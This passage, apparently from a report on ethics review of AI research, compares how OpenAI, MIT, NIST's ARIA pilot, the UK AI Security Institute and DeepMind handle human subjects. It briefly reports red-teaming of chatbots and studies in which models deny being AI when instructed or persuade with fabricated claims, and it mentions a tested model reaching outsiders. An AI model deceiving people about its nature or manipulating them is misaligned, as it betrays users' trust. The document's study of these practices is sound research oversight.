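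The study probably used identifiable private information. People tell ChatGPT things they expect to stay private, and OpenAI can presumably trace an internal identifier to an account, even though Phang and colleagues did not use it to look up anything else about the user. A label recording that someone's conversations suggest emotional dependence is also new private information about that person. Using software to read the conversations makes the study less intrusive, but the definition covers anyone who uses or analyzes such information, with no exception for automated analysis.

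If the Common Rule had applied, OpenAI could not easily have used the exemption for secondary research on existing data, because it kept the labels linked to identifiers and sent surveys to some of the same people. An IRB might still have waived consent, because asking millions of users would have been difficult and the risk to each was low as long as the labels stayed secure.

OpenAI treated experiments differently from observation. Phang and colleagues write that ChatGPT users should not be part of an experiment on emotional health unless they know about it and choose to join, which is one reason they recruited volunteers for the trial. Facebook gave its users no such choice in its 2012 experiment. But OpenAI could regard its A/B test of the flattering update as ordinary product work, which the principle doesn't cover.

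### When a university is engaged in research

A university that works with a private lab must decide whether it is "engaged" in human subjects research, which is OHRP's term for being involved closely enough to take on duties under the rule. The main source is OHRP's *Guidance on Engagement of Institutions in Human Subjects Research*, from 2008. In general, an institution is engaged if its employees or agents do any of the following for a study:

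- intervene or interact with participants to obtain data about them;
- obtain identifiable private information about them;
- obtain their informed consent.

The guidance's examples of intervening include "orchestrating environmental events or social interactions". Assigning someone a warm or a formal chatbot seems close to that.

The list does not include designing a study or helping to write the paper. An institution is also not engaged merely because its staff receive data with code numbers in place of names, provided they cannot readily work out who the people are. Institutions commonly ensure this with a contract that forbids the other partner from sharing the key to the codes.

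The guidance covers non-exempt research that HHS conducts or supports. OHRP describes most of the guidance as recommendations and lets institutions take another approach if it satisfies the regulations. Universities often apply the same test to privately funded studies under their own policies, and they can set a stricter one.

MIT was almost certainly engaged in the trial. Phang and colleagues report that researchers from OpenAI and MIT worked closely together to design and run it, so MIT would have been engaged even if names were removed from the conversations before it received them. In the companion analysis, advising on survey questions would not by itself engage MIT. Cornell similarly concluded that it was not engaged in Facebook's experiment.

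Some collaborations give outside researchers less contact with users. According to *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, an article on the blog of the compliance company Captain Compliance, Anthropic let three external research groups pose their own questions about real Claude conversations and gave them aggregate findings. If the groups received only aggregate findings, their institutions were probably not engaged in human subjects research, but the institution of a group that went on to interview Claude users would be.

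### One study under three arrangements

Suppose a chatbot firm and a university's psychologists want to know whether a warm tone makes people dependent on a chatbot. They plan to give 1,000 volunteers either a warm or a neutral version for a month and survey them every week.

In one arrangement, the firm pays for the study and does all the work with the volunteers. The psychologists choose the questionnaires and analyze a file without names, and a contract bars the firm from identifying the volunteers to them. The university is not "engaged" in the research under the Common Rule, and the rule does not bind the firm, so federal law requires no review, though the university's own policy or a state law might.

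The firm could instead pay the university to recruit the volunteers, obtain their consent and send out the surveys. The university would then be engaged in the research under OHRP's test, and its policy would almost certainly require its IRB to review the study or confirm that it is exempt. The firm would still have no federal duty of its own, but it would have to accept that review to get the university's help.

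Finally, suppose the university wins an HHS grant for the study and hires the firm to do all the work with the volunteers. The psychologists again see only a file without names. But under the guidance, an institution that receives an HHS award for non-exempt human subjects research is engaged in the research even if others do all the work with participants. The firm is engaged too, because its employees intervene with the volunteers and survey them. Unless the study is exempt, both institutions need a federalwide assurance, and an IRB must approve the study before it starts.

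The volunteers have the same experience and face the same risk in all three cases. Companies and universities can therefore choose how much review a study needs by deciding who pays and who talks to the participants. They often have innocent reasons for the choice, since a firm knows its own software best, but a university can require review whenever its researchers help to design a study, regardless of who pays or who talks to the participants.

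### One board for several institutions

Two institutions engaged in the same study don't each have to review it. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has generally required US institutions working together on a federally supported study to rely on a single IRB for the part conducted in the United States. Exceptions include cases where another law requires more than one board or the funding agency decides that a single board is unsuitable. OHRP's guidance index, *Institutional Issues*, lists exceptions that OHRP issued in November 2019 and October 2020.

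Partners in a privately funded study can choose to do the same. They normally sign a reliance agreement, which names the board that will review the study and sets out who must report problems to it. Each institution remains responsible for how its own staff treat participants.

OpenAI and MIT went to WCG together and got one review that covered both. OpenAI therefore didn't have to set up a board for a single trial, and MIT didn't have to ask its own committee to judge a partnership with a prominent company. The drawback is that no second board checks the study. However, boards that review the same study separately often ask for conflicting changes to consent form wording, which delays research without making it much safer.

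### Harvard and "How People Use ChatGPT"

In September 2025, OpenAI published another study of real conversations, this time with an outside academic. Its chief economist had proposed the project that spring to David Deming, a Harvard economist who was visiting the company to present other research (Harvard Gazette, 2025). The resulting National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), reported that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent.

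The privacy measures resembled those in the companion analysis. OpenAI said in its announcement of that analysis, *How people are using ChatGPT*, that it had analyzed 1.5 million conversations without researchers reading any messages. Software removed personal details and sorted the messages into categories. To study users' occupations, the team used a data clean room, a restricted system that lets researchers calculate totals from matched records without seeing the records. The team published no figures for groups of fewer than 100 users, according to the paper *How People Use ChatGPT*.

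Chatterji and colleagues also report that Harvard's IRB approved the study, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention. Readers can't tell from the approval how closely the board reviewed the study, or whether federal rules required a review. Harvard could perhaps have argued that it was not engaged in the research, since Deming seems to have had no access to identifiable information. But of OpenAI's two conversation studies, which used similar data and safeguards, only the one with a Harvard economist as a coauthor has a reported IRB approval.

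People with two employers complicate this further. Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist at the time, is also a professor at Duke University, according to Harvard's D3 research institute. Under OHRP's guidance, Duke would be engaged in the study only if Chatterji worked on it on Duke's behalf. So a professor on leave at a company can do work there that would need review on campus.

### Conferences, journals and funders

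A company with no university partner may still be asked about ethical review when it tries to publish. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist, according to the *Paper Information Checklist*. In one item, authors state whether the paper describes the risks to participants and whether the researchers disclosed those risks and obtained IRB approval or an equivalent. They can answer yes, no or not applicable.

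The checklist mainly makes authors disclose what they did, and it does not require every study of people to have an IRB's approval. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* requires authors to follow their own institution's process, but if there is none, they can use "an equivalent informal process". Anthropic's "informal, internal" review of its 2022 red team might well have been enough. NeurIPS also tells its reviewers that answering "no" to some of the checklist's questions is not normally grounds for rejection.

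In other respects, NeurIPS asks for more than the Common Rule. Its handbook covers direct interactions between "a technical system and human participants", which seems to include a red-teamer typing insults to a chatbot, even if the data aren't about the red-teamer. It also requires researchers to pay crowdworkers at least the minimum hourly rate where they work. These provisions avoid much of the argument over whether crowdworkers are staff or subjects.

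ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for leading language technology conferences, has a similar checklist, with questions about IRB approval and how researchers collected annotations. Reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their assessment. NeurIPS has also faced these questions as an experimenter. For its *AI Reviewing Experiment*, in which consenting reviewers work with a language model, it lists a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin as the principal investigator and that university's IRB as a contact.

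PNAS expects authors to follow the Common Rule regardless of who funds their work, although it still published the Facebook experiment. Many medical journals follow recommendations under which authors must say whether an ethics committee assessed their study. Such policies can influence researchers before they start, because IRBs generally don't approve studies retroactively. But journals receive papers only after the studies have ended, and a company can avoid journals by posting its results online, as OpenAI and MIT first did with the trial.

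Funders can intervene earlier, before a study recruits participants. Human subjects research funded by a federal grant must follow the Common Rule, and a private foundation can make IRB approval a condition of its grant even though no law requires it. If the board refuses approval, the foundation can withhold the money. Foundations have little influence over a company like OpenAI, however, because it can pay for its own experiments.

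## The ARIA evaluation at the US standards agency

The Common Rule often doesn't apply to experiments that a company funds itself, but it does cover research by the staff of a federal agency that follows the rule. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards, piloted a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) in autumn 2024. Red-teamers tried to make chatbots fail, while other people used them for everyday tasks. Before the pilot, NIST promised an ethics review for the everyday users, but it is less clear how it classified the red-teamers.

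### The pilot

Five organizations submitted seven applications to NIST's pilot, according to its report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The pilot had three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, a chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's allergies, diet and preferences, and in Pathfinder it had to give accurate travel information.

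These tasks stood in for more serious ones. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explained in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that a spoiler represented privileged information, such as private data or details of dangerous materials. The substitution kept the work mild for the testers, but a chatbot that reliably withholds the ending of a drama may not be as reliable at withholding instructions for making a weapon.

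NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- **Model testing:** NIST sent each application scripted prompts, such as a request for July 4th hamburgers suitable for someone with celiac disease.
- **Red-teaming:** People tried to break the application's rules, for instance by getting it to recommend a recipe containing a forbidden ingredient.
- **Field testing:** People used the application as they normally would. Before each of the three scenarios, they also had a free session on any topic they liked.

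The red-teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires, which NIST (2025) published with the pilot report. Red-teamers reported how many of their attacks had worked, how much effort the attacks took and what strategy they had used. Field testers rated the chatbot's accuracy and helpfulness, and said whether they trusted it and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Seven annotators judged the 508 conversations.

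*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combined these sources into a risk score from 0 to 10 for three of the applications. For red-teaming, NIST averaged the annotators' ratings with the testers' own. The travel planner got 3.52 from the annotators and 2.24 from the red-teamers, which gives 2.88. NIST did much the same for field testing, then took the highest of the three levels as the overall score. That was the red-teaming score for the travel planner and the field-testing score, 4.29, for the TV application. Greenberg and colleagues had no estimate of uncertainty and warned against using the scores to rank models. The calculation shows that NIST used the testers' opinions as data, as well as the chatbots' output.

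### Who the testers were

Greenberg and colleagues report questionnaire data from 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers. NIST planned to use "federal government volunteers" as field testers in the pilot and to pay subjects in later rounds. It hoped to eventually have hundreds of red-teamers and thousands of field testers.

Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI, recruited red-teamers much more widely. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enroll in the online event it ran with the ARIA pilot in September and October 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models using the ARIA scenarios. The gap between 457 and 51 may exist because the first figure counts everyone who enrolled, while the second counts people whose answers NIST analyzed.

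The online event was also a competition, and Humane Intelligence selected red-teamers for a later, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. It organized that exercise with a US government partner that Kennedy and colleagues do not name, so outsiders can't tell which agency's rules, if any, applied.

### The Commerce Department's rule

The Department of Commerce publishes its own copy of the Common Rule in title 15, part 27 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It uses the same definitions of research and human subject as the HHS version. NIST's Research Protections Office reviews both the agency's own studies and research it funds elsewhere.

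NIST's own statements make it hard for the agency to argue that ARIA is product testing, as a company might for a similar project. In an FAQ, NIST (2024) called ARIA "a research effort" and said that the agency doesn't conduct product testing. Schwartz and colleagues wanted a "generalizable" and reusable evaluation environment, and they ruled out using ARIA for certification or oversight. NIST also assumes by default that an activity is research, as Andrews explained in a 2024 slide presentation, *NIST Human Research Protections Program*. Andrews directed the office, although the slides carry a disclaimer that they don't necessarily reflect official policy.

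Outside partners' projects get a second check, from NIST, that most privately funded university projects don't. *Research Activities Involving Human Subjects, Human Tissue, Data or Recordings*, NIST's clause for organizations applying for funding, sets out the terms, and its full heading adds "Including Software Testing". An applicant who believes a task isn't research, or has no human subjects, may have to justify this to NIST. If the applicant has no IRB and the study appears exempt, NIST can evaluate the exemption itself.

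The office conducts what it calls an administrative review of research that needs an IRB's approval. It confirms that each institution engaged in the work has a federalwide assurance or is covered by one, then checks whether the IRB's risk judgment and approval comply with part 27. It also reviews any substantial change before the researchers make it. Work with human subjects can't begin until NIST's grants officer issues an award that explicitly authorizes it.

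This arrangement makes it harder for a partner to avoid review by deciding that the rules don't apply to it. Cornell decided for itself that it wasn't engaged in Facebook's emotion experiment, and no funding agency had to agree. Under NIST's terms, the agency can ask for a partner's reasoning and reject it. The weakness is that NIST, which provides this second check, also wants the research done.

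### What NIST promised and what it told testers

*Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) promised that all field testing would follow standard human subject protocols and receive the Research Protections Office's approval before anyone enrolled. Although NIST's promises changed during 2024, the August version of the plan retained this one. Both versions use the term "human subjects" for field testers but not for red-teamers, and neither makes an equivalent promise about red-teaming.

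On December 20, *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) extended the promise to "all tests with users", which plainly includes red-teamers. But the pilot's testing was due to end on October 30, so the broader promise is poor evidence of how NIST treated red-teamers during the pilot.

Later evidence suggests that the field testers and red-teamers were treated alike. Greenberg and colleagues call the people who provided the questionnaire data "human study participants". In the sentence giving the numbers of field testers and red-teamers, they include a note on human subject protections and refer readers to NIST's human research protections program. This suggests that the program dealt with both groups, but it is unclear from the note whether the program classified the red-teamers as subjects, found their part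 of the work exempt, or decided that it needed no review.

The list of ARIA documents on NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page doesn't include a determination for either group or a consent form. It does link to each group's orientation slides. NIST's *ARIA Field Tester Orientation* told testers that NIST would log their conversations, that these would "remain anonymous", and that testers would have to give demographic details and describe their previous experience with AI. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* covers attack strategies and measures of success but not data collection. Neither set of slides mentions a right to stop participating.

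Field testers probably received more than the slides. Andrews mentions an "information sheet" for field testing and describes it as consent material. Researchers often use such a sheet in place of a signed form when a study is exempt or carries little risk, so the name is weak evidence of a light review. The promised "approval" could have been a finding that the study was exempt.

### Applying the definitions

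The field testers were human subjects under any ordinary reading of the term. Schwartz and colleagues wanted to know whether people notice when a chatbot gives them bad information and what they intend to do next. One planned measure compared what annotators found in a conversation with what the user had noticed, which would give information about the user as well as the chatbot.

The field testing would probably have qualified as exempt, because adults who agree in advance to plan a meal with a chatbot and fill in a questionnaire fit the exemption for benign behavioral interventions rather well. A reviewer would still have had a few things to check, including whether someone with a nut allergy would know not to trust the recipe. NIST invited people to share their own dietary restrictions with applications that might ignore them, then asked how likely they were to prepare the recommended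 meal.

The conversations could also reveal private information. A request for kosher food or low-sodium recipes can suggest a person's religion or health, and people could type anything in the free sessions. Schwartz and colleagues planned to publish the conversations after removing identifying details. But there were only 19 field testers, all from the federal workforce if recruitment followed the plan, so a colleague might recognize someone from a job title and a travel itinerary.

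Whether red-teamers were subjects depends partly on whether their transcripts are about them or about the models, which is also disputed for Anthropic's crowdworkers. The red-teamers' answers that NIST used in its risk scores were about how many attacks had succeeded and how relevant the chatbot's responses were, so they are mainly about the application. The questions about effort, strategy and whether the red-teamer would use the application in future are harder to describe as being about the application.

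The competition adds to the case for calling the red-teamers subjects, because Humane Intelligence had to score individuals to choose the best 30. Scoring people to fill places in another event isn't necessarily research, but Kennedy and colleagues also set out to assess the benefits of a large, diverse and multidisciplinary red team. An investigator who compares results across people of different backgrounds to assess those benefits is studying the red-teamers. Kennedy and colleagues don't mention ethics review or consent in their short paper.

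On balance, the safest course would have been to treat red-teamers as subjects and check whether an exemption applied. This would have taken NIST little effort, because tricking a chatbot into revealing how a series ends is much milder than coaxing racist abuse out of one. The annotators are the clearest case of research staff, because NIST trained them to apply fixed criteria to other people's conversations. Greenberg and colleagues also distinguish these "human labelers" from study participants.

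### The office's work on AI ethics

The Research Protections Office has also studied how the ethics of research on people might apply to AI. In 2022, its staff and NIST's computer scientists held several discussions about what AI researchers could learn from the Common Rule, according to Andrews. These led to a 2024 article in the magazine *Computer* on avoiding the mistakes of past unethical research. For the 2025 fiscal year, the office funded a comparison of ethical standards in AI research and human subjects research, and a study of whether people could understand ARIA's information sheet. The second study is especially useful because testers have little real choice about taking part if they can't understand the consent document.

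NIST gives similar advice to organizations it doesn't regulate. Its voluntary framework for managing AI risk calls for evaluations with human subjects to meet "applicable requirements (including human subject protection)", as quoted in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). NIST's companion guidance on generative AI suggests letting people withdraw or revoke consent to the use of their data. *Reality Check* (2025), co-written by Schwartz, proposes a new approach to AI evaluation and lists human subject research protocols among the requirements for field testing.

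This advice may matter more as others copy ARIA. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, according to NIST's *Search Publications by* page for one of the manual's authors. A private company doesn't come under part 27 just by following the method with its own money, and there may be no "applicable requirements" for it to meet.

### CAISI and its contractors

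The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is NIST's unit for testing frontier models, the most capable available. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. Because CAISI is part of NIST, part 27 applies to human subjects research by its staff, and the Research Protections Office is the obvious office to review it. CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, has its own ethics review.

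Much testing of frontier models would need no review. If CAISI runs a model through a thousand programming problems, nobody is a subject. If its biologists question a model and grade the answers, they are most plausibly researchers using their expertise. But if CAISI ran an uplift study on planning a cyberattack, the novices taking part would be human subjects, as Active Site's were.

CAISI might try to invoke the rule's exclusion for authorized operational activities in support of national security. Andrews uses three factors to distinguish operations from research. Operational work has a very specific purpose, tied to something such as an ongoing operation or a court order, runs for a short time or to a deadline, and typically involves investigators. Research tends to cover a large suite of tests or products, take longer, and involve researchers. Andrews cites NIST's investigations of disasters,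 such as the collapse of the World Trade Center, as examples of operations.

By these factors, a quick check of one model before a military unit deploys it might count as operational. A trial that measures how much several companies' models help novices looks like research, even if the results later inform national security decisions. But the factors are only guidance, and the exclusion lets each agency determine which of its activities are operational. An outsider who disagreed with Commerce's decision would have difficulty challenging it.

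Human subjects rules apply to private companies when they do research under a federal contract. If CAISI paid a testing firm to run a laboratory uplift study with 100 novices, the firm would need a federalwide assurance and an IRB's approval, although it could run the same study for a private client without either. NIST's funding clause is a good guide to the checks a contractor can expect, but NIST wrote it for grants and similar awards, so a contract's terms may differ.

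A developer that only lends CAISI a model has no duty to review CAISI's work with participants. Sending CAISI the results of the developer's own trial does not by itself bring that trial under the rule. But if the developer also sends recordings in which participants are identifiable, and CAISI's researchers analyze them to learn how novices use the model, CAISI may be doing human subjects research even though its researchers never met the participants.

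## The UK AI Security Institute's own ethics review

CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has published experiments on tens of thousands of people. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so the Common Rule applies to its studies only if a US agency supports them. AISI has reported that a committee inside the British government approved several of its studies, sometimes alongside a university committee, but very little about the government committee's review is public.

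AISI regularly needs ethics review because its Human Influence team studies how AI changes people's attitudes and behavior, often through large randomized trials. AISI's 2026 job advertisement, *Research Assistant*, lists persuasion, manipulation, deception and relationships with chatbots among the team's research topics.

### British rules outside health research

The UK has no general law like the Common Rule. The law requires an ethics committee to approve some studies, such as clinical trials of medicines, and the Health Research Authority's *UK Policy Framework for Health and Social Care Research* sets out principles for health research in general. Researchers who want to work through the National Health Service (NHS) must apply through a national system. But not all UK research needs approval from an NHS ethics committee, according to guidance from RCOT (2026), the professional body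 for occupational therapists. A study that recruits members of the public online and asks about their politics would normally fall outside the health system.

Funders' rules fill part of the gap. UKRI is the main public research funder, and its *Human participants in research* states that a UK ethics committee should always review UKRI-funded research on people. Universities have similar policies for their own staff. These rules don't apply to a study that a government department funds and runs itself.

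Data protection law does cover this work, including when private companies do it. Organizations must have a legal basis for using personal data, tell people what they will do with it, and collect no more than they need. If a project is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the organization must first write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks and how to reduce them. The law gives extra protection to information about health and political opinions, and AISI's studies have collected both. But these duties mostly concern information. They can stop a researcher from keeping a transcript for too long, but they are poorly suited to deciding whether the researcher should have tried to change someone's political views.

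Civil servants also have professional guidance on social research, and departments' chief scientific advisers have signed up to a national statement of research principles. The UK Government's *Guidance to implement the Concordat to Support Research Integrity within government* gives these advisers a role in holding their departments to account for following that statement. This check is real but internal, and a department still largely decides for itself who reviews the ethics of non-health research that it runs alone, and by what criteria.

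### The RealityTest survey

The fullest description of AISI's internal review comes from *REALITYTEST* (2026), a study of whether AI models admit to being AI when people ask. In April 2026, 784 people in 49 countries imagined themselves in conversations with, for example, a customer service agent or a dating match. They typed or spoke what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31 percent of the 3,152 responses asked directly. The researchers asked AI models these direct questions and found that a single instruction never to admit to being AI cut honest answers to between 3 and 27 percent, even among the best performers.

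The researchers counted how many participants asked directly, and they also fed the same questions to models. The count was a study of the participants, who would be human subjects under the Common Rule. In the model tests, the participants were more like crowdworkers who write test prompts. In the United States, the survey exemption would probably have covered the whole study, if all the participants were adults.

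An internal DSIT committee set up to review research with human participants approved the study. It used the Responsible Research Framework, which AISI doesn't appear to have published. The committee considered both ethics and data protection, including whether the study needed an impact assessment. Reviewing the two together makes sense for this kind of research, because the main risk to someone who answers a short survey comes from how their answers are handled.

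The researchers printed the full consent form, so readers can judge part of what the committee approved. Participants could stop at any time by closing the browser and would still get paid in proportion to the questions they had answered. That is fairer than Anthropic's practice of paying its Mechanical Turk workers per completed set.

Other parts of the form are weaker. It listed the principal researcher as the contact both for concerns and for formal complaints from participants who were still unhappy. University consent forms usually give the ethics committee's contact details for formal complaints.

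The form also told participants that any data made public would be "aggregated in such a way that you cannot be identified". AISI then released individual written responses, each with a code for the participant's session, under a license that lets anyone reuse them. The form said only a small number of researchers would have access to the raw data and mentioned only DSIT staff. But outside researchers can apply for the voice recordings, which *REALITYTEST* describes as biometric data that could help identify speakers or train voice-cloning models.

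The practical risk is probably small. The researchers did not collect names, kept demographic details out of the release, and require anyone who gets the recordings to agree not to identify the speakers. They also say the consent form told participants about the plans to release data. Still, a list of individual responses is not aggregated data in any ordinary sense. Comparing the consent form with the release plan is a basic job of an ethics committee, and this one either missed the mismatch or read "aggregated" very loosely.

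### The persuasion experiments

A second study raised harder ethical questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change people's minds better than skilled humans. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted with a persuader, and rated their agreement again. Software randomly assigned them to an AI model, a human, or a control chat unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and champion debaters.

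AI beat every group, including the debaters, whom it beat by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After practicing against the AI, the debaters could match it only when the researchers limited it to writing as slowly and briefly as a person. In a separate experiment with real money, AI increased donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a possible £1, while the fundraisers increased them by about 7 pence.

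All participants gave informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. In the main text, Hackenburg and colleagues do not mention telling participants afterwards which claims were false.

AI's average effect on political attitudes was still detectable when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, though it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A shift that small is hardly an injury, and people often change their minds after conversations. A review board would still have good reason to ask about an experiment's lasting effects on participants' beliefs, particularly when it involves thousands of voters and an AI that sometimes makes things up.

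The "Research Assurance Board" at AISI and the ethics committee of the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of Oxford University, both approved the work. Two coauthors work at Stanford and the London School of Economics, but Hackenburg and colleagues mention no approval from either university. They credit those coauthors with advising on the design and revising the paper, not with running the experiments. Under the American test, such contributions would not normally make their universities "engaged" in the research.

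AISI's policy bars researchers from sharing conversation transcripts with third parties, because transcripts often contain participants' personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. The team published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest.

### What the 2025 studies disclosed

AISI was already running large trials before these two. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 17 language models on 76,977 people in the UK. In one condition, researchers told a model to use fabricated information, which made its claims slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Deliberately exposing people to false political claims is the sort of design that most needs outside review, and two university committees as well as AISI's board reviewed this study.

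*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a gentler experiment, in which 2,858 participants researched issues such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both increased political knowledge about equally. In related experiments, the researchers instructed chatbots to flatter users' existing views or to argue for one side. Afterwards, the researchers explained the study's aims and hypotheses to participants.

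The four papers name their reviewers as follows:

| Study | University committees | Government body, as the paper names it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Oxford Internet Institute, MIT | "a Research Assurance board" at AISI |
| *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* | None | "the local Civil Service ethics committee" |
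| Hackenburg and colleagues | Oxford Internet Institute | "the Research Assurance Board" at AISI |
| *REALITYTEST* | None | "an internal committee" within DSIT |

These could be three names for one committee. AISI is part of DSIT and its staff are civil servants, so the three descriptions could all be accurate. *REALITYTEST* also calls its committee "the board". But a body that provides "research assurance" might have a different job, such as checking scientific quality or security before publication, while a separate committee handles ethics. None of the papers names a member, and AISI doesn't appear to have published a membership list or terms of reference under any of the three names.

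It is also hard to tell how much practice has changed. The political knowledge study reports its approval under reference number 00001, which suggests that it was the committee's first numbered case, though the number could be a placeholder. By 2026, AISI's researchers were describing a named framework and a combined ethics and data protection check. This is more informative than any statement in the 2025 papers, but it doesn't prove that the review became stricter. Whether a university also reviewed a study seems to depend on its coauthors, not its level of risk.

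*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports an AISI trial in which 2,302 people talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Three quarters of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice. The trial probably didn't need an NHS committee's approval, even though some conversations were about health, because the researchers recruited participants online and not through the NHS.

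Before the trial, clinicians, career coaches and relationship counselors graded examples of safe and harmful advice. The researchers used the grades to train a filter that checked every message and replaced harmful ones before participants saw them. Without it, an estimated 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The researchers also told participants to treat the advice with caution, gave them details of mental health support, and measured symptoms of depression and anxiety before the conversation and two to three weeks later. Symptoms got noticeably worse in 6 to 8 percent of participants, but the rate was about the same among people who had only talked about hobbies, so the advice was probably not the cause.

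### Independence

AISI's internal reviewers presumably work for the same department as the researchers, since nothing public suggests otherwise. AISI lists Christopher Summerfield as its research director, and he also supervised the 2026 persuasion study. If the Research Assurance Board consists of AISI staff, some members may have been judging the work of someone senior to them. Summerfield may have had no part in the decision, but outsiders cannot check this.

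AISI's committee may well have an outside member and conflict-of-interest rules, as the Common Rule requires of an IRB. NIST's staff also review their own agency's research, but they apply a published regulation, so the public can at least look up the standard.

Oxford's approval added some independence, since its committee doesn't answer to DSIT. But it was a departmental committee, and Hackenburg, who led the study, is based in that department. Oxford is far more open about its arrangements. Its *Research Ethics Policy* (2026) names the chair of the central ethics committee and the bodies that approved the policy.

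AISI's papers report only that a committee approved the study, and don't mention any conditions or changes. Some internal reviews are reported in more detail. NatCen, a British social research organization, has its own researchers review all its projects against the government's guidance on social research. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026), a report on a citizens' panel that NatCen convened to discuss a sensing technology, explains what NatCen's committee decided. The committee judged the topic unlikely to upset anyone, so it did not ask for details of support services. It was more concerned about how much time the panel would take, and the organizers planned regular breaks and an outdoor activity.

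### Red-teamers, contractors and novices

AISI's published statements about ethics review cover only surveys and online experiments, but much of its work with people takes other forms. *Our Research Agenda* describes cybersecurity experts questioning models to find the limits of what they can do, and specialists in other fields taking part in red-teaming. AISI has not said publicly whether these people go through ethics review. It could reasonably treat most of them as research staff. The professionals AISI recruited through a commercial partner to grade advice for Luettgau and colleagues are in a similar position. But an expert who spends days getting a model to produce criminal plans may find the work distressing.

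The agenda also includes plans for uplift studies of how well less skilled people complete cyberattack tasks. AISI wants to measure human performance on its test tasks to see how hard they are, and to study what people ask AI models about crime, using data from developers and the police. A committee for research with human participants should clearly review the uplift studies and the performance tests, because both involve testing people. The study of criminal prompts could involve highly sensitive records about people who never volunteered, but the committee might not review it unless its remit covers existing data.

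A test can affect people even if it has no participants, as AISI found in July 2026 when a model it was testing reached outsiders. A committee that reviews only studies with recruited volunteers would have had no reason to review that test beforehand.

### The case for keeping review inside

The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can test AI for national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A university committee without security clearance could not properly review a trial of whether AI helps novices with a secret list of tasks. AISI also tests models before their release, when a developer may be unwilling to wait weeks for a committee to meet.

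These are good reasons to have an internal committee, but they don't explain why so little about it is public. The four studies in the table were neither secret nor especially urgent. Thousands of strangers saw the materials, and the 2026 persuasion experiments ran for about seven months. Even for classified work, AISI could publish the committee's criteria, say how many members come from outside the department, and report how many studies the committee approved, changed or refused. It could also give an outside member the necessary security clearance. For urgent tests, the committee could approve a standard design in advance and review only departures from it.

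Participants in secret studies arguably need an outside reviewer most. Readers could compare the *REALITYTEST* consent form with how AISI used the data because the researchers published both. If AISI ran a classified uplift study, nobody outside the government could make that comparison.

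## Google DeepMind's in-house ethics committee and other company reviews

Google DeepMind has tried to combine inside knowledge with outside judgment by having outside academics chair its in-house Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC). DeepMind is based in London, and neither British law nor the Common Rule generally requires ethics review of experiments it funds itself, so the committee is largely voluntary.

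In *Best practices for data enrichment*, a 2022 post on DeepMind's website, Paterson and Hawkins wrote that the company had created HuBREC more than three years earlier and modeled it on academic IRBs. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023), a set of ethical guidelines by a DeepMind scientist, dates the company's "Institutional Review Committee," presumably the same body, to 2019. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) says that outside academics staff and chair the committee. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) mentions only the outside chairs, so it isn't certain that every member comes from outside.

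### From a cooking game to manipulation

HuBREC issues numbered "favorable opinions", the usual British term for ethics approval. Opinion 19/001, apparently its first of 2019, covered an experiment that Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) reported in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They recruited 114 people online to play 20 one-minute rounds of a cooking game with various AI partners and say which partners they preferred. The committee judged the risk minimal. Participants gave informed consent and earned $10.74 on average for half an hour.

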